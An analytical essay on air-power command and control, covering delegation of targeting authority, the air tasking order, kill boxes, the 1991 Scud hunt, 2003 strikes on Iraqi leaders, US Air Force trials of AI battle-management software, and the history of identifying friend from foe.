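The commander at Nasiriyah had a sound reason to intervene, since one bomb in a residential area could have ended support for the patrols. He also had time to do so, because the radar stayed in place long enough for him to photograph it twice. A mobile missile launcher would have left. Intervening also takes a general's attention, because while he guides one pilot to one target, he is not running the other operations under his command.

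Faster communications also tempted other commanders to make tactical decisions themselves. Over Bosnia in 1995, one air commander directed operations down to the tactical level. He told an interviewer that after a single atrocity from the air, NATO "would forever be blamed for crimes". Hinote accepts that reasoning but sets two conditions for a senior commander to take over a tactical decision. The decision must affect the whole campaign, and there must be no other way to reduce the risk, such as explaining the commander's intent, sending the crew better information or training subordinates properly. Nasiriyah clearly meets the first condition, but it meets the second only if sending the same photographs to the pilots would not have been enough.

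### Kenney's forward headquarters and the Danes and Norwegians over Libya

General George Kenney had a different problem in the south-west Pacific in 1942. As General Douglas MacArthur's air commander, he had to be at MacArthur's headquarters in Brisbane, Australia, to plan with the army and navy, but the fighting was in New Guinea, some 1,300 miles away. So he sent Brigadier General Ennis Whitehead to Port Moresby with a small headquarters and the authority to change assigned missions if the weather, new intelligence or the number of serviceable aircraft required it. Whitehead worked directly with the ground commanders and could send them aircraft at short notice. Kenney kept overall responsibility and spent his time on matters such as training and getting more aircraft into the air.

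Kenney had no pre-war American doctrine for this arrangement, and Hinote admires him for fitting his organisation to the situation without it. Air University, the Air Force's college, now presents Kenney's air task forces as an example of centralised command, distributed control and decentralised execution. The description fits, but it came some eighty years later. Kenney did not start from that formula, so his success is weak evidence that it will work as well for commanders who use it.

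In a coalition air campaign, each government keeps a "red card", the right to refuse a target for its own aircraft. Denmark and Norway delegated this decision to national officers in 2011, when each country sent six F-16 fighters to NATO's campaign over Libya. The two governments set limits in advance, and the officers accepted or refused individual targets within them. NATO could therefore give Danish and Norwegian crews targets that had only just appeared, without waiting for ministers. Danish aircraft dropped 923 bombs and Norwegian aircraft 588, large totals for such small detachments.

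Delegation was only one reason for those totals. Both governments also allowed their aircraft to attack targets on the ground, which several of their allies did not. Delegation made strikes faster, but ministers in Copenhagen and Oslo remained answerable for strikes they had never seen on a list. They had, however, decided in advance which kinds of risk they would accept, while Clark's political superiors in 1999 often left that question open until a target reached them.

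### Kometer's four campaigns

Kometer, an Air Force navigator, asked how information technology had affected the tenet. His study began as a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and covers the American campaigns in Iraq in 1991, Kosovo in 1999, Afghanistan from 2001 and Iraq in 2003. He examined five subjects in turn across all four wars: political direction, relations between commanders, the air operations centre (the air commander's headquarters), decisions during missions, and how people in different places shared the work of an attack. He drew on archives and interviews and mapped the connections as feedback loops.

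His main loop starts when politicians fear a particular bad outcome and limit specific actions instead of setting general goals. The theatre commander, who answers for those actions, keeps the decisions instead of delegating them. The air, land and special operations commanders below then have less authority, coordinate less, and don't set up working arrangements between their own units. Hardly anyone notices while the operation stays small. When the fighting changes, the crews find that nobody nearby has both the information and the authority to resolve problems.

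His clearest example came from Afghanistan. General Tommy Franks, the theatre commander, kept target approval at his own headquarters during the early campaign, when small special operations teams were calling in air strikes. In March 2002 the Americans launched Operation Anaconda, a much larger battle in the mountains. The lower-level control centres that normally allocate aircraft and enforce procedures were missing, so ground controllers and aircrews had to manage on their own. Three agencies gave instructions to AC-130 gunship crews, and none of them knew the whole situation.

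Kometer says the command relationships lacked "depth". A force has depth when each point where organisations have to work together has someone with enough authority and information to settle problems there. This differs from requiring fewer approvals. At Anaconda, the crews had plenty of freedom in one sense, because nobody was firmly in charge of them, but it helped them little.

Franks and his subordinates changed the arrangement before invading Iraq in 2003. The air commander led the targeting process, but Franks still approved the results. A table set out which urgent targets subordinates could approve themselves. Franks's staff could follow the air headquarters' work on shared software without taking it over. During the first three weeks, a targeting cell launched more than 50 rapid strikes, some as little as 15 minutes after an intelligence tip.

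The cell was still inside the air operations centre, so this delegated authority to the air commander's staff more than to aircrews. Kometer explains that only the centre could combine the map of friendly forces, video from the sensors and contact with everyone else involved. But the centre did not always know more than the crews. Some pilots who were about to fly home with unused bombs asked troops on other radio frequencies whether they needed them, then called the centre for clearance. The centre usually could not tell what the target was, let alone whether it was valid, so it had to either refuse the attack or trust the people on the spot.

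The comparison between Afghanistan and Iraq is suggestive, but Kometer warns that the differences between the two wars make it hard to be certain. Franks had more time to prepare in 2003, and the invasion was the kind of war American forces had trained for. Four campaigns by one country, all with American control of the air, are not enough to separate the effect of command relationships from those advantages.

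Kometer's practical rule depends on whether the commander can work out the required actions in advance, and whether different organisations will have to keep adjusting to one another while they carry them out. A commander can centrally plan and run a single missile strike on a fixed building, but not air support for troops in a moving battle. For air support, the commander should set goals, have subordinates write the plans, debate those plans with them, give someone authority wherever organisations have to coordinate, and then monitor the results.

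A superior who delegates planning can still object to the plan. In 1991 Dick Cheney, the Secretary of Defense, thought the military was not taking the hunt for Iraqi Scud missiles seriously enough. He asked to see the air tasking order, the daily order that assigns every sortie, and found it unsatisfactory. He told the commanders to fix it rather than rewriting it himself. They did so, with some grumbling, and remained responsible for making the plan work.

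### Are aircraft a special case?

Van Creveld based his preference for decentralisation on 25 centuries of military history. American joint and Army doctrine also tends to favour it. Airmen reply that his lesson comes mostly from armies, whose units can rarely help one another across a whole front, whereas aircraft can and are always in short supply.

Even armies can decentralise too much. In the Gettysburg campaign of 1863, Robert E. Lee gave his cavalry commander, J. E. B. Stuart, broad discretion, and Stuart was absent when Lee needed him at the start of the battle. Van Creveld also treated the choice as a matter of degree. He described centralisation and decentralisation as "perversely interlocking", because giving a subordinate more freedom leaves the commander fewer options, and vice versa.

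The airmen's reply is strongest when demand suddenly shifts. During Operation Medusa, a NATO offensive near Kandahar in September 2006, troops needed far more air support than planners had expected. Two other large operations in eastern Afghanistan, under a separate American command, needed aircraft at the same time. The air headquarters moved aircraft between all three and had the carrier *Enterprise* hurry to the coast of Pakistan to provide more. Once at the battle, the pilots worked directly with controllers on the ground. Hinote presents this as an example of the tenet working properly, and it closely resembles the example of the four corps. His account comes from the headquarters' side. It also reports that an American A-10 pilot mistakenly attacked a Canadian company, a failure that central allocation could not have prevented.

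In western Iraq, the US Marines reserved their aircraft for their own troops. Marines consider this essential because they train as one air and ground team under one commander. But they ranked their requests separately from everyone else's, so nobody could tell whether the least urgent mission flown for Marines mattered more than the most urgent request refused in Baghdad. Hinote reports that more requests went unmet outside the Marines' area, but he doesn't say how many more. That loss has to be weighed against the close teamwork the Marines gained.

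Ground commanders have a fair complaint against pooling, too. They may have to ask a headquarters hundreds of miles away for aircraft, wait while their soldiers are under fire, and then hear that they have gone elsewhere. Lieutenant General Pete Quesada, who supported American ground troops in Europe in 1944, thought good cooperation could come only from daily contact. A pool that keeps moving aircraft around makes that contact harder.

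The case for controlling aircraft centrally holds only as long as they are scarce and can reach the whole theatre. Short-range helicopters and drones cannot move between distant battles, so Hinote sees little to gain from central control once a commander has shared them out. As more surveillance aircraft arrived in Iraq, the Army assigned some to subordinate units more or less permanently and kept others that it could pull back for urgent tasks. The Air Force was partly responsible for the scarcity, because its leaders had generally preferred a few very capable aircraft to many cheaper ones.

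Airmen also had an institutional interest in the argument, because a rule that an airman must control all aircraft is a reason to have a separate air force. This does not make the rule wrong, but it helps to explain why officers became reluctant to question what began as a sensible judgment about sharing scarce aircraft. Hinote would replace the slogan with questions about the kind of operation, where flexibility is most needed, how many aircraft there are, how far they can reach, and who has the clearest view of the situation. The answers can conflict, as they did in Iraq and Afghanistan, where bombers and tankers were scarce enough to justify a common pool, but local knowledge was a reason to let airmen in Baghdad and Kabul plan how the aircraft were used each day.

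### When headquarters goes silent

All these arrangements relied on headquarters surviving and staying in contact. American commanders could take that for granted in Iraq and Afghanistan, but China or Russia might attack their command centres with missiles and jam their communications. The U.S. Air Force's *AFDP 1-1 Mission Command*, issued in August 2023, calls for training airmen to carry out missions when they are cut off from higher-level decision makers. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes the doctrine's admission that recent decades had "typified centralization at all levels".

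Hinote and Kometer ask when a commander should delegate, but a commander no longer has that choice once headquarters has lost contact with subordinates. Either the subordinates will decide or nobody will, so the commander can only determine beforehand how well prepared they are.

Galey, an Air Force air battle manager, argues that everyone should share the same picture of the battle, but that most decisions should stay with the people closest to it. He borrows from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied industrial accidents and found that small faults spread quickly through "tightly coupled" systems, in which each step depends on the one before, with little slack. A force that needs approval from one headquarters for every attack is tightly coupled, and an enemy can stop it by blocking the approvals.

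The Dowding system, Galey's favourite historical example, supports his argument less well than he suggests. Sector stations waited for a group commander's decision and saw only the tracks near their own airfields, whereas Galey describes a system that shared information widely and left the stations to send up fighters. The Battle of Britain supports dividing decisions among several levels but is poor evidence for giving everyone the whole picture.

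Jamming that cuts a squadron off from permission also cuts it off from information, which is a harder problem. The isolated squadron has only its existing orders and the last picture it received, which grows less accurate by the minute. Galey proposes that commanders explain their purpose and limits in advance, delegate specific powers, and state when control passes from one headquarters to another. This means deciding earlier, so it relies on a forecast. The same limitation appears in the U.S. Air Force's basic doctrine, according to which orders that state a purpose and leave the method open work best when the assumptions behind them are likely to stay valid.

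Commanders also have to decide what crews should do when they lose contact with headquarters. If crews need approval for each attack, they have to stop when the radio link fails. The U.S. Air Force instead recommends "command by negation", under which subordinates act unless a superior forbids it. Crews can then carry on without a link, even when a superior is trying to call them back. Requiring approval is safer when a wrong attack would be disastrous, while command by negation is safer when doing nothing would be.

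Galey would require central approval only when the risk of escalation is high, forces are extremely scarce, or the consequences are irreversible. He warns that if planners call every mission sensitive, headquarters will end up making every decision again. The exception for scarce forces could have that effect on its own, because airmen have always justified central control by scarcity, and aircraft become scarcer as a war destroys them. The longer such a war lasted, the stronger the case would become both for pooling the remaining aircraft and for letting isolated commanders use them without asking.

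## Giving orders to a whole air force and changing them in flight

Commanders who pool aircraft have to coordinate every crew's target, time and route. American-led air forces do this with the daily air tasking order, which also assigns each sortie (one flight by one aircraft) its weapons and identification codes.

In the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition against Iraq flew 2,000 to 3,000 sorties a day. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How to Command and Control a War* describes the order for these sorties as a 600-page computer document. Lieutenant General Charles Horner, the air commander, drew it up. The magazine's *Airpower Opens the Fight* credits the order and the pilots' skill with keeping aircraft from many services and nations out of one another's way.

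### Three days from objective to attack

Each order goes through six stages. Suppose an army commander wants to cut the supplies reaching an enemy division. The air commander first agrees on that objective with the theatre commander and the other services. Target specialists then propose a target whose loss would serve the objective, in this case a bridge. Weapons specialists work out which bombs and how many aircraft it would take to bring down a span, and the air commander divides the available sorties between the bridge and competing targets. Planners write the order, fitting the strike around tankers, escorts and other traffic, and send it to the units. Crews plan and fly the mission while headquarters redirects any whose target has changed. Finally, analysts study pictures of the bridge, and their findings help set the next objectives.

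The cycle takes roughly 72 hours, so headquarters works on several orders at once. While crews fly Wednesday's order, planners write Thursday's and target specialists choose targets for Friday's.

A hypothetical entry for the bridge might contain the items below, although real entries pack them into codes and abbreviations.

| Item | Example | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Call sign and aircraft | Viper 11, two F-16s | Controllers know whom they are talking to |
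| Weapons | Two 2,000-lb laser-guided bombs each | Ground crews load the aircraft overnight |
| Target | Highway bridge, north pier, with coordinates | No other flight wastes bombs on it |
| Time on target | 02:10 to 02:15 | Jamming aircraft cover these five minutes |
| Refuelling | Tanker call sign, place and height, at 01:25 | The F-16s can reach the bridge and return |
| Control | Radar aircraft's call sign and radio frequency | Headquarters can reach the crew with a change |
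| Identification codes | Numbers to set in the transponder | Friendly defences can recognise the flight |

The pilots choose their formation and direction of attack, within the special instructions that accompany each order, but they have much less freedom over timing. If they take off 20 minutes late, the tanker may be refuelling someone else and the jamming aircraft may have left. A planner who moves one strike may therefore have to change several other entries.

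An order also has to reach the units that will carry it out. In 1991 the US Navy's aircraft carriers could not receive the Air Force's order electronically, so naval aircraft collected copies in Saudi Arabia every day and flew them out to the ships. The trip used up hours that carrier crews needed for planning, and headquarters had to send later changes separately.

### Permission tied to space and time

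Crews often find targets that are not in the order. Whether they may attack depends largely on where the target is, because near the front they might hit friendly troops. A ground commander draws a fire support coordination line ahead of the troops, usually along a river or road that pilots can recognise. Short of the line, crews attack only under the ground commander's control, normally through a forward air controller who knows where the troops are. Beyond it, they can attack without that commander's permission, but they must warn any commander whose forces might be in danger.

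Suppose the line follows a river 15 miles ahead of the leading troops. If two pilots with bombs to spare see enemy guns five miles beyond the river, they report what they are about to do and attack, provided the rules of engagement (the standing orders on when and against whom they may use force) allow it. If the guns are five miles short of the river, the pilots first have to find a forward air controller, who may know of a friendly patrol hiding nearby. An army rocket battery can fire at the nearer guns on its own commander's authority, but before firing across the river it has to tell the air headquarters, because aircraft may be in the rockets' path.

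Soldiers and airmen often disagree about where to place the line. Moving it farther from the troops gives army rockets and helicopters more room and aircraft less. In the last days of the 1991 war, army corps placed the line far ahead of their troops, and airmen complained that retreating Iraqi units escaped across ground that aircraft could no longer attack freely.

A kill box is a marked block of space and time in which commanders allow specified attacks without further coordination. In 1991 planners divided Kuwait and southern Iraq into squares about 30 miles across and sent flights to search them. Under current American doctrine, aircraft may attack targets in a "blue" kill box. Both aircraft and artillery may attack in a "purple" one, and a measure such as a minimum height for aircraft keeps them apart.

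Suppose headquarters opens a blue kill box from 14:00 to 16:00. At 14:40 two pilots find trucks towing guns inside it, identify them as enemy and attack without asking anyone. If they find the same trucks at 16:05, or a mile outside the box, they need clearance. A rocket battery that detects the trucks at 14:40 needs headquarters' agreement before it fires. Even inside the open box, the pilots must identify what they are attacking, and a hospital keeps its protection.

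The closing time protects friendly troops. If the nearest troops are 30 miles from the box at 14:00 and advance at 10 mph, they arrive at 17:00, an hour after the box closes at 16:00. At 20 mph they would arrive at 15:30, when pilots could still attack without asking. Someone would then have to close the box early and make sure every crew hears about it.

### The hunt for Scud launchers

A three-day cycle is quick enough for a bridge, but against a vehicle even minutes matter. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three* reports that an Iraqi Scud missile launcher could move five miles from its launch site in ten minutes, leaving an aircraft with 78 square miles to search. The search area is a circle:

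area = π × (speed × time)²

Doubling the delay quadruples the area, to about 314 square miles after 20 minutes. After an hour it is more than 2,800 square miles. The road layout and rough ground would keep launchers out of part of the circle, but crews could hide them under cover.

Before the war, allied intelligence had identified 64 fixed launch positions in western Iraq. The tasking order was designed to allow strikes on such targets, and aircraft destroyed or disabled them in the opening days. But the Iraqis never tried to launch from these positions and used mobile launchers instead.

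The *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), the official history of the air campaign directed by the historian Eliot Cohen, described the Scud hunt as "undoubtedly the most frustrating and least satisfactory aspect of the air campaign" (quoted by the blogger secretaryrofdefenserock in *Square Peg in a Round Hole*). The survey recorded 88 launches. Even crews already patrolling the launch areas, who sighted a mobile launcher on 42 occasions, could locate it well enough to release weapons only eight times.

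Allied aircraft flew 2,493 sorties against Scud targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two*. That was about 28 sorties for every missile Iraq launched. Time magazine reported that American commanders had announced they had destroyed 16 mobile launchers. United Nations inspectors later found no hard evidence that air attacks had destroyed any. Many of the supposed launchers turned out to be fuel trucks or similar vehicles.

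The hunt may still have helped. GulfLINK (1996), a Pentagon online archive, reports that launches fell from an average of five a day in the first ten days to one a day in the last 33, and attributes the fall to the intensity of the hunt. That is plausible, because a crew that has to keep hiding fires less often even if nobody hits its launcher. But Iraq may also have been saving missiles, and the launch counts alone cannot separate the two explanations. The threat also continued, and on 25 February a Scud hit an American barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, killing 28 people.

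### Taking off without a target

After the war the US Air Force taught its staff to treat an attack on a fleeting target as a chain of six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. If the target is a missile launcher, for example, a satellite or drone detects a suspicious vehicle (find), and analysts identify it and its exact location (fix). An operator keeps a sensor on it as it moves (track). Staff choose an aircraft and a weapon, check the rules and get approval from whoever has the authority (target). The crew attacks (engage), and analysts work out what the attack achieved (assess).

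If a drone keeps the launcher in view, the search circle stops growing, and a ten-minute wait for approval delays the attack without adding 78 square miles to search. In 1991 the coalition usually saw only the flash of a launch and couldn't track the launcher afterward.

Air forces can reach targets sooner by launching aircraft before anyone knows what they will attack. The tasking order still lists their weapons, tankers and a place to wait, but no target. Kometer describes many aircraft circling over Iraq during the 2003 invasion while the air operations centre in Saudi Arabia gathered intelligence and sent them coordinates. At 500 mph, an aircraft waiting 100 miles from a target arrives in 12 minutes, while one at a base 800 miles away needs 96 minutes after take-off.

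If each pair of aircraft can wait overhead for three hours, keeping one pair there all day takes 16 sorties, plus tankers, and some crews will return without dropping their bombs. The planning software of the time made this harder. The Mitchell Institute (2021), an American airpower think tank, recounts that the software's designers had assumed a rigid tasking cycle, which did not suit Afghanistan or Iraq. Tanker planners in Qatar found the software's fuel calculations unusable, did them by hand and typed in the results so that they would appear in the daily order.

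### Fast strikes on Iraqi leaders

The 2003 invasion tested whether a faster chain produced better results. American commanders called fleeting targets of high priority "time-sensitive". Human Rights Watch's *Conduct of the Air War* cites an Air Force tally of 156 attacks on them: 102 on suspected weapons of mass destruction, 50 on Iraqi leaders and four on terrorists. (Kometer's figure of more than 50 rapid strikes is probably a narrower count.)

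On 7 April, American intelligence reported that Saddam Hussein and perhaps one or both of his sons were meeting in the al-Mansur district of Baghdad. Forty-five minutes later, a B-1B bomber dropped four 2,000-pound satellite-guided bombs on a house there. The flight took about 12 minutes, which left staff about 33 to interpret the report, plan the attack and get a decision from their superiors. A Defense Department official told Human Rights Watch that staff had too little time to estimate the harm to civilians adequately. The bombs killed an estimated 18 civilians, and Hussein was not among the dead.

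The report's location reportedly came from a satellite phone, and the manufacturer claimed accuracy only to within 100 metres. Half of the bombs of this type fall within 13 metres of their aim point. If the caller was equally likely to be anywhere in a circle of 100 metres' radius, the chance that he was within 25 metres of its centre was

(25 ÷ 100)² = 1/16

or about 6 per cent, however accurately the bombs fell. This is a pessimistic case, because position errors tend to cluster near the centre and intelligence staff reportedly had a human source as well. But the source turned out to be wrong, and more accurate bombs could not have compensated.

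Human Rights Watch counted 50 air strikes on Iraqi leaders, none of which killed its intended target. The Pentagon has acknowledged attacking 50 such targets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Notes Toll of Cluster Bombs, Strikes in Iraq*. If the strikes were independent and each had at least a 6 per cent chance of success, all 50 would fail less than one time in 20. They probably were not independent, since many relied on the same kind of phone data.

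The organisation investigated four of the strikes on site and found that they had killed 42 civilians. Four strikes are too few to estimate the civilian deaths from all 50, and investigators were more likely to hear about strikes that killed people.

A strike can miss a leader because he left before the bombs arrived or because he was never there. Striking faster helps only in the first case. In the cases Human Rights Watch examined, local people repeatedly said they believed the leaders had not been present. They may not have known, but American officials did not know either. After the strike on al-Mansur, Major General Stanley McChrystal of the Joint Staff said the military had no firm assessment of who had been in the building.

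Commanders also had reason to distrust the phones. On 3 April, four days before that strike, US Central Command told its own troops to stop using the same brand because the enemy might have compromised the service. Iraqi leaders probably assumed the Americans were tracking their phones, and may have used the phones to mislead them.

Assessment should have revealed that the reports were wrong, but a senior Central Command official told Human Rights Watch that the process was "broken" and could not keep up with the fighting. Crews could attack within an hour of a report, and the strikes continued because nobody found the errors quickly enough.

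Speed alone does not explain the failures. Many targets among Iraqi forces in the field also appeared at short notice, yet Human Rights Watch found no civilian casualties from air strikes on those forces except where aircraft had dropped cluster bombs. It also found only one reported case in Iraq of aircraft mistakenly attacking a civilian vehicle. A crew can often see that its target is a tank, but nobody could see who was inside the house in al-Mansur.

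### Software that drafts the plan

Most of the 45 minutes on 7 April went on desk work, which the US Air Force is now trying to shorten with software. Its experiments are called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Each runs for about two weeks in Las Vegas. Programmers from companies and the Air Force build tools alongside battle managers, the officers who direct aircraft during a mission, and then test the tools in simulated combat.

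*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes the first experiment, in which the battle managers worked through one scenario without the new tools and then a similar one with them. This design compares the same people under both conditions, but they had more practice by the second scenario, which may explain some of the improvement.

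Official figures for the next two experiments appear in the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) and another article by Henley, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. Henley works in public affairs for the wing whose squadron hosts the experiments. The DASH 2 times come from a general's remarks to The War Zone, reported in *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*.

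| Experiment | Task | Teams building software | Time with or by software | Time for people alone | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Deciding which actions are possible, permitted and desirable | 5 | One-seventh of the unaided time | No figure in minutes | Errors about equal to people's |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Matching weapons to targets | 7 | About 8 seconds | 16 minutes | Accuracy about equal to people's |
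| DASH 3, September 2025 | Drafting courses of action | 7 | Under 1 minute | About 19 minutes | Best tool 97% workable, people 48% |

The last row compares the best tool with typical human performance, and the Air Force has not published scores for the other tools. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, gave further reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately set problems outside the participants' normal training, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship. Participants used unclassified substitutes for their usual systems and had to absorb about 20 pages of new material. The company behind the best tool had converted all of that material into a form its software could use. The experiment is good evidence that software can apply a large, unfamiliar briefing faster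 than people under stress, but weaker evidence about experienced staff doing their usual job.

Faster drafting also gives officers more options to check. In DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, about 300 per problem. Some were unworkable, such as one that used an infrared-guided weapon in cloud. An officer who takes a minute to check each option needs ten minutes to check ten, even if the software wrote them in seconds. To save most of that time, officers would have to check fewer options or trust a tool to rank them.

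Drafting courses of action is one of 13 decisions in the Air Force's model of battle management. If software made all 13 in sequence, with an independent 97 per cent chance of getting each one right, only about 67 per cent of the sequences would be free of error. People checking between steps would catch some errors, but the checks would take time. Ohlund said that none of the DASH 3 tools was ready for operational use. The simulation did not fully include weather, so staff had to announce events such as airfield closures themselves.

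None of the published accounts describes a trial with deliberately false intelligence. A planning tool given the report of 7 April could have saved some of the 33 minutes at headquarters, but it would have planned a strike on the same house unless it also flagged the location as doubtful.

The Air Force has since made the tests harder. In May 2026 seven teams linked software tools that identified possible targets, matched weapons to them and drafted courses of action. One captain said his team could complete five or six taskings in the time one had taken before, but Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis of the data was still under way (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management*, 2026). In July the organisers changed the rules of engagement while a scenario was running, according to Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in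 latest DASH*. A plan that was allowed when the software drafted it could be forbidden by the time a crew was ready to attack. Henley gives no figures for how often the tools caught the change.

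## Telling friend from enemy beyond sight

Every order to attack depends on someone being able to tell an enemy from a friend. On 6 September 1939, three days after Britain declared war on Germany, Fighter Command learned how easily identification could fail.

Early that morning, coastal radar stations reported aircraft approaching Essex from the east. The stations faced the sea, but the equipment that should have rejected echoes from aircraft behind them had failed, so British aircraft flying inland looked like an incoming raid. Headquarters ordered up six Hurricanes from North Weald in Essex, but the sector controller sent the whole squadron, and other squadrons followed. These fighters were also behind the radar, so their echoes could make the apparent raid look larger.

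None of the pilots had been in action, and few had ever seen a German aircraft. Two Spitfire pilots mistook the Hurricanes for Germans and shot down two of them, killing Pilot Officer Montague Hulton-Harrop. The Spitfires' leader, Adolph Malan, later claimed he had called out a warning at the last moment, but neither pilot heard one, and a court martial cleared them both. RAF wits named the incident the Battle of Barking Creek, after a place several miles away that was a standing joke in the music halls.

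A working radar would have prevented the alarm, but the two pilots would still have had no procedure for telling British aircraft from German ones.

### Pip-squeak and the transponder

The RAF's sector controllers located their own fighters by an automatic signal called pip-squeak. A clock switched the radio from speech to the signal in a set quarter of each minute, even if the pilot was in mid-sentence, and each section of a squadron had a different quarter. Three ground stations took bearings on the signal. Plotters pulled a string across a map along each bearing, and the fighters were roughly where the strings crossed. If observers reported unknown aircraft at the same spot, the controller could infer that they were his own fighters. Pip-squeak could identify aircraft only by this kind of matching.

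An identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder is a radio that replies automatically when a radar signal reaches it. On early sets, the reply appeared on the radar operator's screen as a second mark just behind the aircraft's echo. The first British version, in 1939, worked only with the main coastal radars and was hard to adjust. An improved version worked with several kinds of radar, but it arrived just as the Battle of Britain was starting, and the RAF did not install it widely until afterward. Later systems send a coded question and accept only the correct coded reply.

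### What silence proves

A correct reply is good evidence of a friend, provided the enemy has not captured the equipment or broken the code. The lack of a correct reply is much weaker evidence of an enemy. Stillion (2015) points out in *Trends in Air-to-Air Combat*, a study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, that a friend with faulty equipment, battle damage or the wrong code will also fail to reply correctly.

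The chance that a silent aircraft is hostile depends heavily on how many friends are in the air. Suppose that enemies never reply correctly, that a fraction f of friends fail to reply, and that a pilot is equally likely to meet any of the aircraft in the air. With E enemies and F friends, Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability in the light of evidence, gives

chance that a silent aircraft is hostile = E ÷ (E + f × F)

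The table uses Stillion's working figure of 5 per cent for friendly transponders that fail during a mission. The two Iraqi rows use his rounded counts of sorties in the 1991 Gulf War. The numbers in the other two rows are invented.

| Situation | Friends | Enemies | Silent friends | Chance that a silent aircraft is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched battle | 20 | 20 | 1 | 95% |
| Iraq, first day | 1,300 | 100 | 65 | 61% |
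| Iraq, day four | 800 | 25 | 40 | 38% |
| A few enemies among a large strike force | 300 | 4 | 15 | 21% |

The transponders are equally reliable in every row. A pilot who fired at every silent aircraft would usually be right in the first battle and wrong about four times in five in the last. (Stillion expects about 75 failures on the first day in Iraq, although 5 per cent of 1,300 is 65. His conclusion that the odds were roughly even holds for either number.)

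More reliable transponders would help less than one might hope. For a pilot to be 95 per cent sure on day four that an aircraft that doesn't reply is an enemy, friendly transponders could fail no more than about once in 600 missions. Counting airliners, which the formula leaves out, would make a missing reply even weaker evidence of an enemy.

### When missiles outranged the eye

For the first fifty years of air combat, pilots had to get close to hit anything. The effective range of an aircraft's guns was still only about 500 metres in the early 1960s. The American F-4 fighter then went to Vietnam with radar-guided missiles that could, in theory, hit a target 10 nautical miles (about 18.5 km) away.

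The missiles' designers built them to defend American cities and fleets against Soviet bombers. They expected the bombers to fly high along predictable routes, and controllers to know where every friendly aircraft was. Over North Vietnam, the targets were agile fighters, often too low or too far away for American ground and ship radars to detect, and they mixed with hundreds of American aircraft (last row of the table).

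To be certain whether an aircraft was friend or enemy, a crew had to see it. Stillion puts the practical limit of an unaided visual search at about two nautical miles, because sharp vision covers a cone only about two degrees wide. If a pilot is searching a patch of sky 90 degrees wide and 20 degrees high, an aircraft seven nautical miles away may be large enough to see, but each glance has only about one chance in 450 of landing on it. At two nautical miles, his peripheral vision can detect the aircraft, which raises the chance to about one in five.

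American crews therefore generally closed in until they could see the target, sometimes because the rules of engagement required it and sometimes because they did not trust their IFF equipment. Stillion counts only two confirmed kills beyond visual range in the whole war.

Having to identify aircraft by eye meant that American crews lost the chance to shoot first. Two jets approaching head-on at 500 knots each close from ten nautical miles to two in about 29 seconds. A crew that spent those seconds waiting to see the enemy aircraft came within reach of its guns and short-range missiles, and might by then be too close to use a radar missile. American crews shot down only about two North Vietnamese aircraft for each one they lost in air combat. Nobody knows how much visual identification contributed to that poor ratio, since the missiles were also unreliable and the crews had little training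 in fighting other fighters. Nobody knows how many friendly aircraft it saved, either.

By 1972, however, a crew could sometimes fire at a target it couldn't see, if a controller or the crew's own equipment had identified the target as hostile and no friendly aircraft were thought to be near.

The most useful of that equipment came from the Middle East, where Israel recovered Soviet-made transponders from MiG fighters it had shot down in the 1967 Six-Day War. The US Air Force used them to develop Combat Tree, which it had fitted to some F-4s by 1971. Combat Tree could pick up the replies that MiGs' transponders sent to their own ground radars, or trigger a reply by sending the interrogation signal itself. It identified MiGs up to 60 nautical miles away, three times as far as the F-4's radar could detect them.

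Combat Tree let crews identify an enemy aircraft by its transponder's reply instead of guessing what silence meant. That reply was positive evidence, however many friendly aircraft were in the air. North Vietnamese pilots could defeat Combat Tree by switching off their transponders, but their own controllers would then have had more trouble telling them from Americans.

The Air Force also fitted some F-4s with a telescope and television camera that could follow the radar's target. Crews could then recognise another fighter at ten nautical miles or more, so they could obey a rule requiring visual identification and still use a long-range missile.

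### Two proofs over Iraq

By 1991 some American fighters could also identify an aircraft by its engines. Spinning compressor and turbine blades leave a pattern in a radar echo, and the fighter's software compared this pattern with those of known engines. The technique is called non-cooperative target recognition because it needs no reply from the target.

Coalition pilots in the Gulf War needed two independent sources of identification before firing, unless a radar aircraft had declared the target hostile. Only the F-15C, which had both engine recognition and an IFF interrogator, could meet the requirement by itself.

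The day-four figures show how much a second source can improve identification. Suppose engine recognition labels 90 per cent of enemy aircraft and 5 per cent of friendly ones as enemy. (These rates are invented.) Among the 65 silent aircraft, it would label 22 or 23 of the 25 enemies and two of the 40 friends as enemy. The chance that a silent aircraft is hostile is 38 per cent, but it rises to about 92 per cent if engine recognition also labels the aircraft as enemy.

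This calculation assumes that the two tests fail for unrelated reasons. France and Iraq both flew the Mirage F1, so a French Mirage with a broken transponder could have failed both tests. Two sources are also no better than one if both rely on the same mistaken report.

In practice, pilots rarely had to combine the evidence themselves. The coalition kept E-3 AWACS (Airborne Warning and Control System) radar aircraft circling over Saudi Arabia and Turkey, where they could detect aircraft on the runway at about three-quarters of Iraq's air bases. An aircraft that has just left an Iraqi runway is almost certainly Iraqi, whatever its transponder does, and radar operators can keep identifying it that way as long as they don't lose its track or confuse it with another.

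The US Air Force had tried something similar over Vietnam with an older radar aircraft, the EC-121, which eventually carried equipment like Combat Tree. But the EC-121 usually had a mission crew of only about five and lacked good radio links to the fighters. An E-3 carried 13 to 19 controllers and other specialists, enough to support several groups of fighters at once.

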